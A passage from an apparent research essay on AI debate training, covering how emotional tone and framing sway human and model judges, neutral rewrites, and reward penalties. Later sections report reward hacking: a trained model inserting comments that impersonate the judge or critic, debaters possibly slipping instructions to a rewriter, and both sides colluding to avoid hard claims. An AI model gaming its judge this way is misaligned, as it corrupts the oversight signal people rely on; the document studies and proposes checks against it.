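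Anger is also hard to isolate in an experiment. Kalny, Turner and Walter (2024) note that the methods used to provoke it may provoke other emotions too. In a follow-up to the experiment with GPT-4o, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, asked people which emotion they felt most strongly as they read 1,000 short arguments containing fallacies, 800 of which models had made more emotional. Readers who felt anger or disgust rated an argument as less convincing than readers who felt nothing did, but the anger may not have caused the low rating, because a bad argument can itself make a reader angry.

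In the same experiment, the emotional versions were barely more convincing than the originals, by 0.04 standard deviations, but people were worse at identifying the fallacy in them. Their accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 to 0.48. Emotional wording could therefore make a judge reason less well without changing the verdict, and a test based only on verdicts would miss this.

### Rhetoric in full debates

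Liu and colleagues tested rhetoric, though not outrage, on people who read whole debates. A language model wrote 68 debates about four detective stories, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. Four of the debates were ordinary. In the other 64, one debater used one of four tactics:

- anchoring, which kept returning to a fact from the opening;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
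- jargon, which described ordinary facts in technical or legal terms;
- verbosity, which made the argument longer.

Among the 369 people whose verdicts counted, debater A won 66.9% of verdicts when A used a tactic and 49.7% when B did. Verdicts shifted toward the side using the tactic by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the gap between those two rates.

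The separate content and style plans were meant to keep the case constant, but of the four tactics, only jargon changes the presentation alone. Verbosity added another reason and more facts, anchoring changed where an earlier fact appeared, and a fallacy changes the reasoning, which a neutral rewrite is supposed to keep. The estimated shift was 11.1 points for verbosity and 7.2 for jargon (interval −3.9 to 17.8). None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect on its own.

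The average shift has other weaknesses as a guide to outrage:

- In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of people picked A, slightly more than when A used a tactic. The whole gain over the ordinary debates therefore came from B's tactics. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this may be chance.
- The screening for debates that moved model judges probably made the human shift larger than it would be for an unselected set.
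- The opponent's speeches stayed the same when a debater used a tactic, so the opponent never pointed the tactic out. A trained debater would have a reason to do so.
- Every debate had to score highly on a rubric that included respectful conduct, so a speech full of insults might not have passed.

Liu and colleagues also found that people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But each story used only one order, so the two stories in which the correct accuser spoke first may have been easier. Showing each debate in both orders would have separated the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

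### Why judges can't report the effect themselves

The debates about detective stories suggest that people would not answer reliably if asked whether a debater's tone had swayed them, although asking would take much less work than collecting a second verdict. After giving their verdicts, 55% of the people who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing biased debating, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% named the tactic. People who said they were familiar with the tactic were just as likely to side with the debater who used it.

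The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side picked it as the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate. Perhaps noticing the tactic helped them resist it. However, they named the side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided against a debater may be more willing to call that debater biased. Asking beforehand would not solve the problem, because the question would prompt judges to look for tricks.

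Judges' explanations don't reveal the influence either. Among people who read a manipulated debate and said they relied mainly on physical evidence, 69% sided with the manipulated debater. Their reason was sensible and may well have been sincere, but the rhetoric could still have affected which evidence seemed important.

Even an honest and observant judge would have trouble telling whether tone affected their verdict. Suppose someone reads A's furious speech about the ambulance station and says that the anger was off-putting but the two deaths were decisive. To know whether the anger mattered, they would need to know what verdict they would have given after reading the calm version instead. Disliking the anger doesn't show that it changed their verdict. The Dutch students thought the angry speaker less appropriate, yet their agreement didn't measurably change. Having a separate group judge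 the calm version avoids the problem because nobody has to explain what influenced them.

### Can a model judge stand in for people?

If a model judge supplies the reward during training, the test should use that same model, whether or not it judges as people do. A model might substitute for human judges when people will give the final verdicts but there are too many debates for them to judge twice.

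Chen and Eger also tested 11 language models, whose average results resembled those of the human judges. The models kept 48 to 68% of their judgments when the emotion changed, and for all but one model, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt it. But the models were poor at matching the majority human judgment in individual cases. They scored between 0.27 and 0.49 at predicting which argument people preferred or how emotion affected that preference, where random guessing scores about 0.33. GPT-4o did best on three of the four tasks. Some of the mismatch must come from the human judges, who often disagreed with each other, and newer models may do better. Still, a penalty for one debater in one debate depends on the individual case, so similar averages are of little use in setting it.

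Liu and colleagues dropped a planned comparison between people and models, but they published the verdicts of the six models that screened their debates. The models shifted toward the manipulated side by about 25 percentage points, roughly three times the human shift calculated the same way. This exaggerates the difference, because Liu and colleagues used the same verdicts to choose which debates to keep. The four ordinary debates, in which neither side used a tactic, did not go through this selection. The models and the people disagreed there too, with the models picking A in 9 of 24 verdicts (38%) and people picking A 71% of the time.

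A single model also can't represent the variety of human judges. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, found that emotional arguments were more convincing to conscientious, open and agreeable people. Rewriting the same speech in a neutral style could therefore shift the verdicts of two panels with different personalities differently, and a model that matched one panel would be wrong about the other.

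A model judge may still be useful for deciding which debates people should check. A designer could measure the model's verdict shift in every debate, pick 50 debates with large shifts and 50 with small ones, and have separate groups of people judge the tone-keeping paraphrases and the neutral rewrites. By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a 9-point shift would take nearly 1,000 people per set, though the actual number would be somewhat higher because the effect varies between debates. If the human shift is clearly larger in the debates where the model's shift was large, the model is a reasonable filter, even if its estimates for single debates are unreliable. Without the small-shift debates, the designer would miss speeches that sway people but barely change the model's verdict.

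## Framing that survives a neutral rewrite

The neutral version of A's ambulance speech still says that two people would die "so that an official can balance a budget". The rewrite removes the insults, but the speech still presents the choice as lives against money and leaves out that the money would pay for screening. A rewriter can't fix this without changing A's argument.

### Two kinds of framing

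Some framing describes the same facts in different words. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. A second group read about the same programs described by how many people would die, which was 400 under the certain program. Only 22% of them chose it.

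Other framing stresses some facts or values over others. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed people one of two television news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one treating it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Viewers of the free-speech story were more willing to let the Klan speak. Both stories could be accurate, but they contained different information. James Druckman (2001) called this kind emphasis framing and the first kind equivalency framing.

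A faithful rewrite can remove much of the first kind. Suppose the ambulance station treats 400 emergency patients a year, and closing it would raise the deaths among them from four to six. A debater could truthfully say that deaths would rise by half, or that survival would fall from 99% to 98.5%. A rewriter could turn both into "deaths would rise from four to six among 400 patients". This only works if the transcript contains all the numbers. A mentions only the two extra deaths, and a rewriter who looked up the other numbers would be adding evidence.

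Descriptions that look equivalent may also mean different things to readers. When David Mandel (2014) reran the disease problem, many people took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and the framing effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200."

Emphasis is much harder to remove because every argument has to select some points over others. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays written for public debates by people and language models, and found that essays on opposite sides sometimes used the same supporting point. In a debate about doping in sport, one AI essay argued that the current ban favors wealthy athletes, who can afford drugs that escape detection, so sport should allow doping under medical supervision. Another argued that allowing doping would favor wealthy nations, which can afford better drugs, so the ban should stay. On average, 12.7%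 of the supporting points in an AI essay reappeared in an essay on the other side, compared with 6.5% for human essays. The framing here is in how the writer connects the point to a conclusion. A neutral rewrite has to keep that connection because it is part of the reasoning.

### Calm ways to frame the ambulance debate

Neither column below contains an angry word. Mary Hill and her heart attack are invented.

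| Route | Framing that helps A | Framing that helps B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected facts | The average journey would take 12 minutes longer. | The station costs as much as a screening program. |
| One person or a number | Mary Hill, 71, survived a heart attack because the ambulance came in time. | Closure would cause two deaths a year, and screening would prevent six. |
| Order | The two deaths come first. | The six prevented deaths come first. |
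| Who acts | The city would cause two deaths. | Two more deaths would occur. |
| Comparison | Two deaths against a balanced budget | Two deaths against six |
| Omission | No mention of the screening program | No mention of the promise to the villages |

A rewriter has to keep the same facts and omissions. It could put the facts in a standard order, but the order may be part of the reasoning, as when A mentions the city's promise because it explains why the deaths would be a betrayal. A researcher can test whether order matters with a separate version of the speech.

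Mary Hill's story is harder to make neutral. The rewriter could call her "a 71-year-old resident", but it has to keep her story in some form because her survival is evidence that the station saves lives. How much a single victim sways people is uncertain. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave about twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about hunger. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no such difference.

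Naming who acts falls between the two kinds of framing. "The city would cause two deaths" and "two more deaths would occur" describe the same deaths, but only the first assigns responsibility to the city, which is one of the points the debaters dispute.

### When the proposal itself is the offense

An argument's choice of comparison can provoke outrage even when its wording is calm. Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock (1997) used the term taboo tradeoff for setting something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. A tragic tradeoff sets one sacred thing against another, such as one life against another.

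Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, the administrator had to decide whether to pay for a transplant that would save a young boy or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. People judged the administrator more harshly for thinking about this for a long time, even if the boy got the transplant. In another version, the administrator had to choose which of two boys to save, and people thought better of the administrator for taking a long time. Seriously weighing a child's life against money was enough to draw harsher judgment, without anyone in the story saying anything inflammatory.

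A and B present the same plan as different kinds of tradeoff. A says the city would trade lives for savings, which makes the tradeoff taboo. B says two people would die so that six could live, which makes it tragic. A neutral rewrite keeps both descriptions because they are part of the arguments themselves. A's central claim, for example, is that "it is wrong to trade these lives for savings."

Suppose A wins 70% of verdicts with the tone-keeping paraphrase and 69% with the neutral rewrite. The judge may have found A's reasons convincing. Or the proposal may have outraged the judge equally in both versions, and that outrage could have decided the debate without causing any verdict shift. So a stable verdict shows only that the difference in tone had little effect, not that the judge was free of outrage. The same applies to a model judge, which may have learned people's reactions to taboo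 tradeoffs from their writing, whether or not it feels anything.

### Information and rhetoric in AI persuasion

Large experiments on people suggest that much of an AI's persuasive power comes from the claims it makes, and a faithful rewrite would keep those claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed a political issue with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

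The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. This figure measures an association, because the researchers randomized the strategies but not the number of claims. A strategy that produces more claims may also change the length or tone of the replies.

A later series of experiments came closer to isolating the cause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per message and persuaded people 4.1 points more than debaters who had trained against it. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its advantage disappeared. The limit changed length, speed and information together, so the experiment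 can't show which mattered most. But the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so strong language does not seem to explain its advantage.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, concluded that their models persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence. PsyPost reported that the chatbots became less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. The remaining persuasion must have come from something else, such as values, stories or style.

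These results don't show that people were responding to good reasons. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. One model in the 2025 experiments made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% with other strategies. A neutral rewrite would keep the false claims along with the true ones. But each of these conversations had only one persuader, whereas in a debate the opponent can challenge a false claim or supply a missing fact.

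The results may also apply only to opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much AI conversations changed people's attitudes and how much they increased petition signing. A debate verdict is more like an opinion than like signing a petition, so the studies of attitudes are probably more relevant.

Emotional content may matter more to people than to model judges. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people and models responded to replies that challenged a view. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%. The writers chose their own strategies, so the emotional replies may have differed in other ways. Still, a model judge might underestimate how much a calmly told story about Mary Hill would sway a human panel.

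### Content and form in legal arguments

Suttle and Lillis (2026), whose legal study was the earlier example of order effects, also tried to separate an argument's content from its rhetorical form. They took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed and had language models argue each side in at most 300 words. In one experiment, a model argued against a copy of itself. Both copies received the facts, but only one received a summary of the arguments from the real case.

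The better-informed copy won more often in all eight matchups between two advocate models and four judge models. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the 68% result was statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight out of eight would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time, but the matchups were not independent because they shared advocates and cases. The summary helped the weaker advocate, GPT-4o, more than it helped GPT-5.1, which could probably have produced most of the arguments without it.

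So the extra content seems to have helped a little. But the two copies also wrote different speeches, and Suttle and Lillis had no paraphrase that kept the content and changed the form. They say they can't quantify how much each contributed.

Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Neither ranked GPT-4o last among the four advocates, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The model judges were apparently responding to something that the graduates did not consider important, which could have been content or form.

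When the two sides made different numbers of arguments, the four Qwen judges chose the side with more arguments 55 to 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro chose that side 43 to 45% of the time. Rewriting a speech in a neutral tone would not change how many arguments it contains.

### What the paraphrase controls measured

*Argument Collapse* also reports which essays evaluators preferred. All six evaluators were models, not human readers, though some had been trained on human preferences. They favored essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays over essays with a unique one. Skywork, a reward model, did so in 75% of the debates for human-written essays, and in 74% when it scored only a short statement of the main argument. The choice of argument therefore seems to affect the evaluators' preferences even without the essay's prose.

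Kim and colleagues then compared human and AI essays that made the same main argument. Given only the short statements, the reward model Skywork favored the AI version in 84% of debates, and in 78% after the researchers paraphrased the human statements. For ArmoRM, another reward model, the figure rose from 78% to 85%.

In this control, the preference for AI-written statements mostly did not depend on the exact wording of the human ones. But the researchers paraphrased only the human statements, so the AI statements may still have had a more appealing style. The paraphrasing may also have made the human statements slightly worse, as Kim and colleagues suspect from one evaluator's results. The control did not test the effect of emotional tone.

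Research on self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favor its own answers, raises a similar question. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) studied reading-comprehension questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and a rival's was right. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made judges choose the correct rival more often. They then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both would be in the judge's style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but self-preference rose.

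The researchers concluded that once the style was the same, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Another possibility is that a judge asked to paraphrase an answer it thinks is wrong makes that answer less convincing. If the researchers' explanation is right and also applies to debates about values, neutralizing both speeches could give the judge's existing opinions more influence over the verdict, and part of a change in the verdict might come from those opinions.

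In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model restyled both answers, and self-preference shrank but did not disappear. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than a panel of two other models did before restyling, and 7.2 points more often afterwards. But the new style was "attractive", not neutral, and the researchers checked that the meaning had survived only by plotting numerical representations of the texts, which could easily miss a lost claim. The remaining gap could come from content or from traces of the old style.

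There is also evidence that judges don't favor their own content. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this without using model-written text. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then scored all the sets. The choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet self-preference vanished once the analysis controlled for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. Judges did, however, score a set higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen it. In a debate test, the judge should therefore not learn which model wrote which speech.

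Self-preference that survives restyling is thus weak evidence that framing survives a neutral rewrite. *Framing Matters* provides more direct evidence. In the comparison described earlier, stressing a particular value flipped many more decisions than paraphrasing with the framing unchanged.

### When neutral words do the framing

A rewriter can also introduce framing by choosing words that are too mild. In a study of about 1,900 Americans, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) found that people judged an action more favorably when its description used an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation", instead of a disagreeable one, such as "torture". A detailed account of what happened reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. People also considered both descriptions largely truthful, so a judge who reads a euphemism may not suspect that anything is missing.

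The grammar of a sentence can have a similar effect. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky (2010) had people read about accidents, such as a restaurant fire. Some read that "she toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed the person more and wanted them to pay more. Wording still mattered when people had watched a video of the event they were judging, Janet Jackson's famous "wardrobe malfunction" at the 2004 Super Bowl.

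A model rewriting for neutrality could easily make both changes. It could turn "The city would leave two people to die" into "the closure would be associated with two additional fatalities", which removes the city and weakens the causal claim. If A then loses votes, the euphemism may be the reason, but the test would attribute the loss to the removal of outrage. This error would tend to hurt whichever debater accuses someone of causing harm, because that debater needs to name an actor and a harmful act.

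The rewriter can reduce the risk by describing the act itself. In the kidney debate, that means writing "paying people for a kidney" instead of "stripping the poor for parts," which condemns the practice, or "compensated donation," which makes it sound generous. The rewriter should also keep the original actor in each sentence, so that the rewrite doesn't change who appears responsible. The Reddit dilemmas are another reason for this, since changes in point of view flipped about a quarter of the verdicts.

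Some words have no neutral substitute. Replacing "exploitation" with "use" deletes a moral claim, as in the Wikipedia edits. Replacing it with "taking unfair advantage" keeps the claim but sounds nearly as critical. In such cases the rewriter should keep the claim and accept its tone.

### Is moral emotion evidence?

All of this assumes that a judge would do better without the emotional tone, which is disputable. Amia Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, argues that anger can be a fitting response to injustice and a way of appreciating it. On this view, someone who knows every fact about the ambulance plan but feels nothing about the two deaths may have failed to grasp something. Leon Kass (1997) made the bolder claim that disgust, in crucial cases, expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into arguments. If that is true, a rewriter that keeps only what it can list as a claim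 will lose part of the case.

Martha Nussbaum (2004) replied that disgust is a poor guide, because people have directed it at minorities and at harmless conduct. She considered anger a better guide, because an angry person can usually name a wrong and others can check whether it happened. A neutral rewrite fits her view fairly well, because it keeps the alleged wrong and lets the judge examine it.

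There is a further objection that applies to AI debaters in particular. A person's outrage can be evidence of a serious wrong if that person is outraged more often by serious wrongs than by minor ones. In terms of odds,

new odds of a serious wrong = old odds × *P*(outrage | serious wrong) / *P*(outrage | no serious wrong)

If a calm colleague expresses outrage at 60% of serious wrongs and 10% of minor ones, the colleague's outrage multiplies the odds that a wrong is serious by 6. A debater that has learned to win through outrage might express it 90% of the time in both cases, which leaves the odds unchanged. In the debates by Carro and colleagues, the same model argued both sides, so its tone could hardly indicate which side was right.

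The ratio may not be exactly 1, because a convincing outraged speech is probably easier to write about a serious wrong. The tone may also draw the judge's attention to a consideration they would skim over in a calm speech. But the debater can do that in plain words, by saying the harm is grave and explaining why.

The case for removing a debater's own outrage is fairly strong, but it is weaker for quoted anger from the people affected. A villager whose husband died waiting for an ambulance is not rewarded for winning the debate, and the judge may learn from her anger how much the loss matters. But a debater can search for the angriest villager, and one quotation doesn't show how many others agree. No rewrite can reliably remove the judge's own outrage at the proposal, and on a question of value that outrage may be part of how the judge reaches a view.

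### Bringing the remaining framing to light

To look for framing that survives a neutral rewrite, a researcher can deliberately change the content, for example by restoring an omitted fact. A never mentions the screening program, so the researcher could add a sentence about it to A's neutral speech. The judge has already read about the program in B's speech, so the addition gives the judge no new information. If A's win rate falls from 52% to 40%, the omission was probably helping A.

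But A now appears to concede a point to B, which a judge can reasonably take into account. The researcher could avoid this by putting the fact in a short background note before both speeches, and comparing the verdict with the one reached when a note of the same length covers something irrelevant. If neither debater had mentioned the fact, the note would give the judge new information, so a different verdict might be a better one.

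Another way is to reverse the comparison, as in the reversal test that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed for people who oppose a change mainly because it is a change. Suppose the city already runs the screening program but has no ambulance station, and someone proposes replacing the screening with a station. Two fewer people would die for lack of an ambulance, but six more would die for lack of screening. A judge who opposes both this plan and the original one seems to favor whatever already exists.

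The judge may have good reasons, though. In the original debate, the city had promised the villages an ambulance, and people may have chosen where to live because of it. The reversed case contains no such promise unless the researcher adds one. If it includes a promise of screening and the judge still opposes both plans, the promises could explain both verdicts, so the test has not shown an inconsistency.

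The third way is to let the opponent describe the choice differently. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) found that people who heard two competing frames tended to choose the side that matched their own values, while a single frame could pull them away from it. But competition doesn't always cancel out framing. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) found that a strong frame could beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often. They judged a frame's strength by how compelling people found it, and a compelling frame may not be true or relevant.

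In the ambulance debate, the researcher could give B one more sentence: "My opponent compares two lives with a budget, but the money would save six." A should get an equally long reply, so that B doesn't gain just from having the last word. If the judge switches to B, A's comparison probably influenced the original verdict. However, B's sentence also corrects a misleading claim, and a judge is supposed to change sides after a good rebuttal.

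## Turning the verdict shift into a penalty

In the invented figures for the ambulance debate, A wins 66% of the time when a paraphrase keeps the outrage and 52% of the time after a neutral rewrite. The designer can lower A's reward, retrain the judge, or set the verdict aside for a person to review, depending on what they think went wrong.

| Response | Assumed fault | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
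| Lower the debater's reward | The debater exploited a weakness in the judge | Rewrites and extra verdicts throughout training, and deductions for some debaters who did nothing wrong |
| Retrain the judge | The judge gives weight to something irrelevant | Training data, and a risk that the judge also stops noticing relevant differences |
| Set the verdict aside | Unclear, so neither verdict can stand without review | Reviewers' time, and fewer debates to train on |

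The 14-point shift could be the debater's fault or the judge's. If the judge overreacts to anger, a penalty can teach this debater not to exploit that, but the next debater still could. Retraining the judge would address the cause, but it isn't an option when the judges are people.

Setting verdicts aside lets a losing debater avoid the loss. If each side gets 0.5 when a verdict is set aside, a debater with a 30% chance of winning does better by making the verdict depend on tone. Leaving such debates out of training has a milder version of the same problem, because a furious speech that loses never counts against the debater. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence that draws don't help. It describes training a model to solve math problems while a copy of the model criticized the solutions. In preliminary experiments,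 debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

### How large the deduction should be

Let *p* be A's chance of winning with the tone kept and *q* its chance with the neutral rewrite, both estimated from repeated verdicts. The simplest sensitivity penalty gives

reward = *p* − λ(*p* − *q*) = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*q*

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the formula to the ambulance debate and to the reverse case, where the tone costs A 14 points.

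| | No penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone helps (*p* = 0.66, *q* = 0.52) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Tone hurts (*p* = 0.52, *q* = 0.66) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

If A had written the neutral version itself, there would be no tone to remove, so *p* and *q* would both be 0.52 and the reward would be 0.52 for any λ. When λ is 0.5, outrage still raises A's reward from 0.52 to 0.59. When λ is 1, only the neutral version counts and outrage makes no difference. When λ is 2, the 14-point gain from outrage becomes a 14-point loss.

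The verdict-shift penalty grows with the gain from tone, and any λ above 1 makes the penalty larger than the gain. A word penalty deducts the same amount however much the outrage helps.

When λ is exactly 1, the judge doesn't need to see the original speech, so the designer can neutralize every speech before judging and use that verdict as the reward. But this reward doesn't push the debater toward a calmer tone, and a model that writes furious speeches at the start of training may still write them later, when people read them. Setting λ slightly above 1 would give the debater an incentive to write more calmly.

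These figures start from the paraphrase. If a designer instead starts from A's original speech, which won 70% of the time, and deducts the same 14 points with λ at 1, A gets 0.56. That score includes the 4 points A seems to have gained from its exact wording.

### When the tone costs votes

The last row of the table shows a problem with the formula. When A's tone puts the judge off, the penalty becomes negative and raises A's reward. With λ at 2, A gets 0.80, which is more than the 0.66 it would get for writing calmly. A debater with a strong case could learn to write in an off-putting tone to get the higher reward.

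A one-sided penalty removes the refund:

reward = *p* − λ · max(0, *p* − *q*)

It gives the same rewards as before when tone helps, and 0.52 for every λ when tone hurts. A penalty on the absolute difference, λ|*p* − *q*|, would lower the reward to 0.45, 0.38 or 0.24, depending on λ. That penalizes A twice, since its tone has already lost it 14 points with the judge. Human and model judges both sometimes react against emotional language, so cases where tone hurts would occur in practice.

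The absolute difference is more useful for deciding whether to retrain the judge or set a verdict aside, because a judge that marks a speaker down for anger is as sensitive to tone as one that marks the speaker up.

### Charging debaters for the judge's noise

Suppose A's speech is calm, *p* and *q* are both exactly 0.5, and the designer estimates each from eight verdicts. The two estimates will still differ by 0.20 on average. With λ at 1, an absolute penalty therefore lowers A's score by an average of 0.20, even though A's tone had no effect. A one-sided penalty lowers it by 0.10, because the errors are as likely to help A as to hurt A. With 200 verdicts per version, the average penalties fall to 0.04 and 0.02.

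The penalty that arises from chance differences between verdicts also depends on how close the debate is. If A wins 95% of the time with either version, the absolute penalty averages about 0.07 with eight verdicts, compared with 0.20 in an even debate. Debaters would lose the most on balanced questions, where a debate is most useful. The designer can estimate the average chance penalty by comparing two batches of verdicts on the same text, and then add it back to the debaters' scores.

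The original formula doesn't have this bias, because errors in the two directions cancel out, but its reward becomes noisier as λ grows. If both versions get the same number of verdicts and have similar winning probabilities, the variance of the reward is (1 − λ)² + λ² times what it would be without a penalty. That factor is 1 when λ is 1, and 5 when λ is 2. Setting λ to 1 therefore avoids rewarding repellent speeches, penalizing the debater for noise and adding variance, but it leaves the debater indifferent to its own tone.

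A word penalty never charges a debater for the judge's noise, but its classifier makes systematic errors, and more readings won't average those out.

### What a debater might learn instead

Both penalties encourage a debater to move its framing from wording into content. A sensitivity penalty can also discourage insinuations that a word penalty misses, so it pushes the debater harder toward framing through its choice of facts, examples and comparisons. This may be an improvement, because an opponent can answer a misleading comparison more easily than a sneer. But it may also make the debater better at selective argument.

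The debater also has a reason to tailor its speech to the rewriter. Its reward rises with *q*, so it gains from any emotional material that survives the rewrite, such as angry quotations. It might even learn to slip instructions to the rewriter into its speech. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues trained their model without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. A word penalty creates a similar incentive to tailor the speech to the outrage classifier.

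A designer can look for this by occasionally using a rewriter that the debater has never trained against. If *q* is much lower with the new rewriter, and its rewrites still contain every claim, the debater has probably adapted to the old one.

Penalties can also change the relationship between the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Each debater then always has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues kept this property by giving one side the share *r* of the judge's votes and the other side 1 − *r*. If each debater also pays for its own gain from tone, the total becomes

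total reward = 1 − λ(A's gain from tone + B's gain from tone)

and the two can raise it by cooperating. Some cooperation would be harmless, such as both staying calm. But they might also both avoid moral claims that the rewriter tends to mishandle, and the judge would get a poorer debate. When one model plays both sides, as is common in training, it could learn such a habit more easily.

A word penalty has the same drawback, as did the deduction that Kenton and colleagues used for critiques over a word limit. Their training still worked, so a small departure from zero-sum doesn't necessarily make training fail.

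The designer can also avoid this by estimating *p* with both speeches paraphrased and *q* with both neutral. A then gets the reward (1 − λ)*p* + λ*q* and B gets the rest, so the total is always 1. If both debaters gain equally from outrage, their gains cancel out in this version, but that doesn't affect the reward when λ is 1, because only the neutral debate counts.

### Training the judge to ignore rewording

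If the fault is in the judge, the designer can train it to give similar scores to different versions of the same text. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) did this with a reward model in *reWordBench*. They first tested existing reward models on 28 kinds of alteration that should not change which of two answers is better, such as paraphrasing both answers, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. Accuracy often dropped sharply. On math problems, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

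They then trained a new model to minimize

loss = (*R*(*y*) − *s*)² + α(*R*(*y*) − *R*(*y*′))²

averaged over the training data. Here *y* is an answer, *s* is its rating in the data, *y*′ is a paraphrase by Llama-3-70B, and *R* is the model's score. The first term keeps the score close to the rating, and the second keeps the scores of the answer and its paraphrase close to each other. Wu and colleagues set α to 10, so a gap of 0.2 between the two scores costs 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, as much as missing the rating by 0.63.

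The table compares a model trained in the standard way with one trained on this loss. Each cell lists the standard model's result first.

| Test items | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, altered | Drop, all alterations (points) | Drop, paraphrases only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
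| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The drop can shrink even when the model gets worse. On ordinary chat, it shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on altered items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on untouched ones. On safety items, the new model was less accurate on both, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on untouched items than on altered ones.

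The hard chat items, where the two answers differ subtly, are probably the closest to a balanced debate. On these items, the model became much steadier under most alterations but barely improved on paraphrases. Paraphrasing is the alteration most like a neutral rewrite, and the only one the model had trained on.

Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on untouched items may be inflated because models can overfit to a familiar benchmark. In support of this, when each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or picked responses for further training, a model judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of cases.

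None of the alterations specifically removed emotional tone. A designer could adapt the method by using a neutral rewrite as *y*′. However, the first term also needs a rating *s*, and no one has the correct rating for a speech about values. The designer could use people's verdicts on neutral speeches, but the judge would then learn those people's values along with their indifference to tone.

### Stable for the wrong reason

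A judge that gives every answer the same score makes the second term of that loss zero. Such a judge is perfectly stable but useless, as Wu and colleagues note of robust but low-quality models. The first term prevents this extreme, but a large α can still push the judge toward scores that vary too little.

Faulty rewrites can do more specific damage. If the neutral versions in the training data often omit the claim that closing the ambulance station would be wrong, the penalty trains the judge to score speeches the same with or without that claim. The judge will then easily pass a later test of tone because it has learned to ignore part of the argument.

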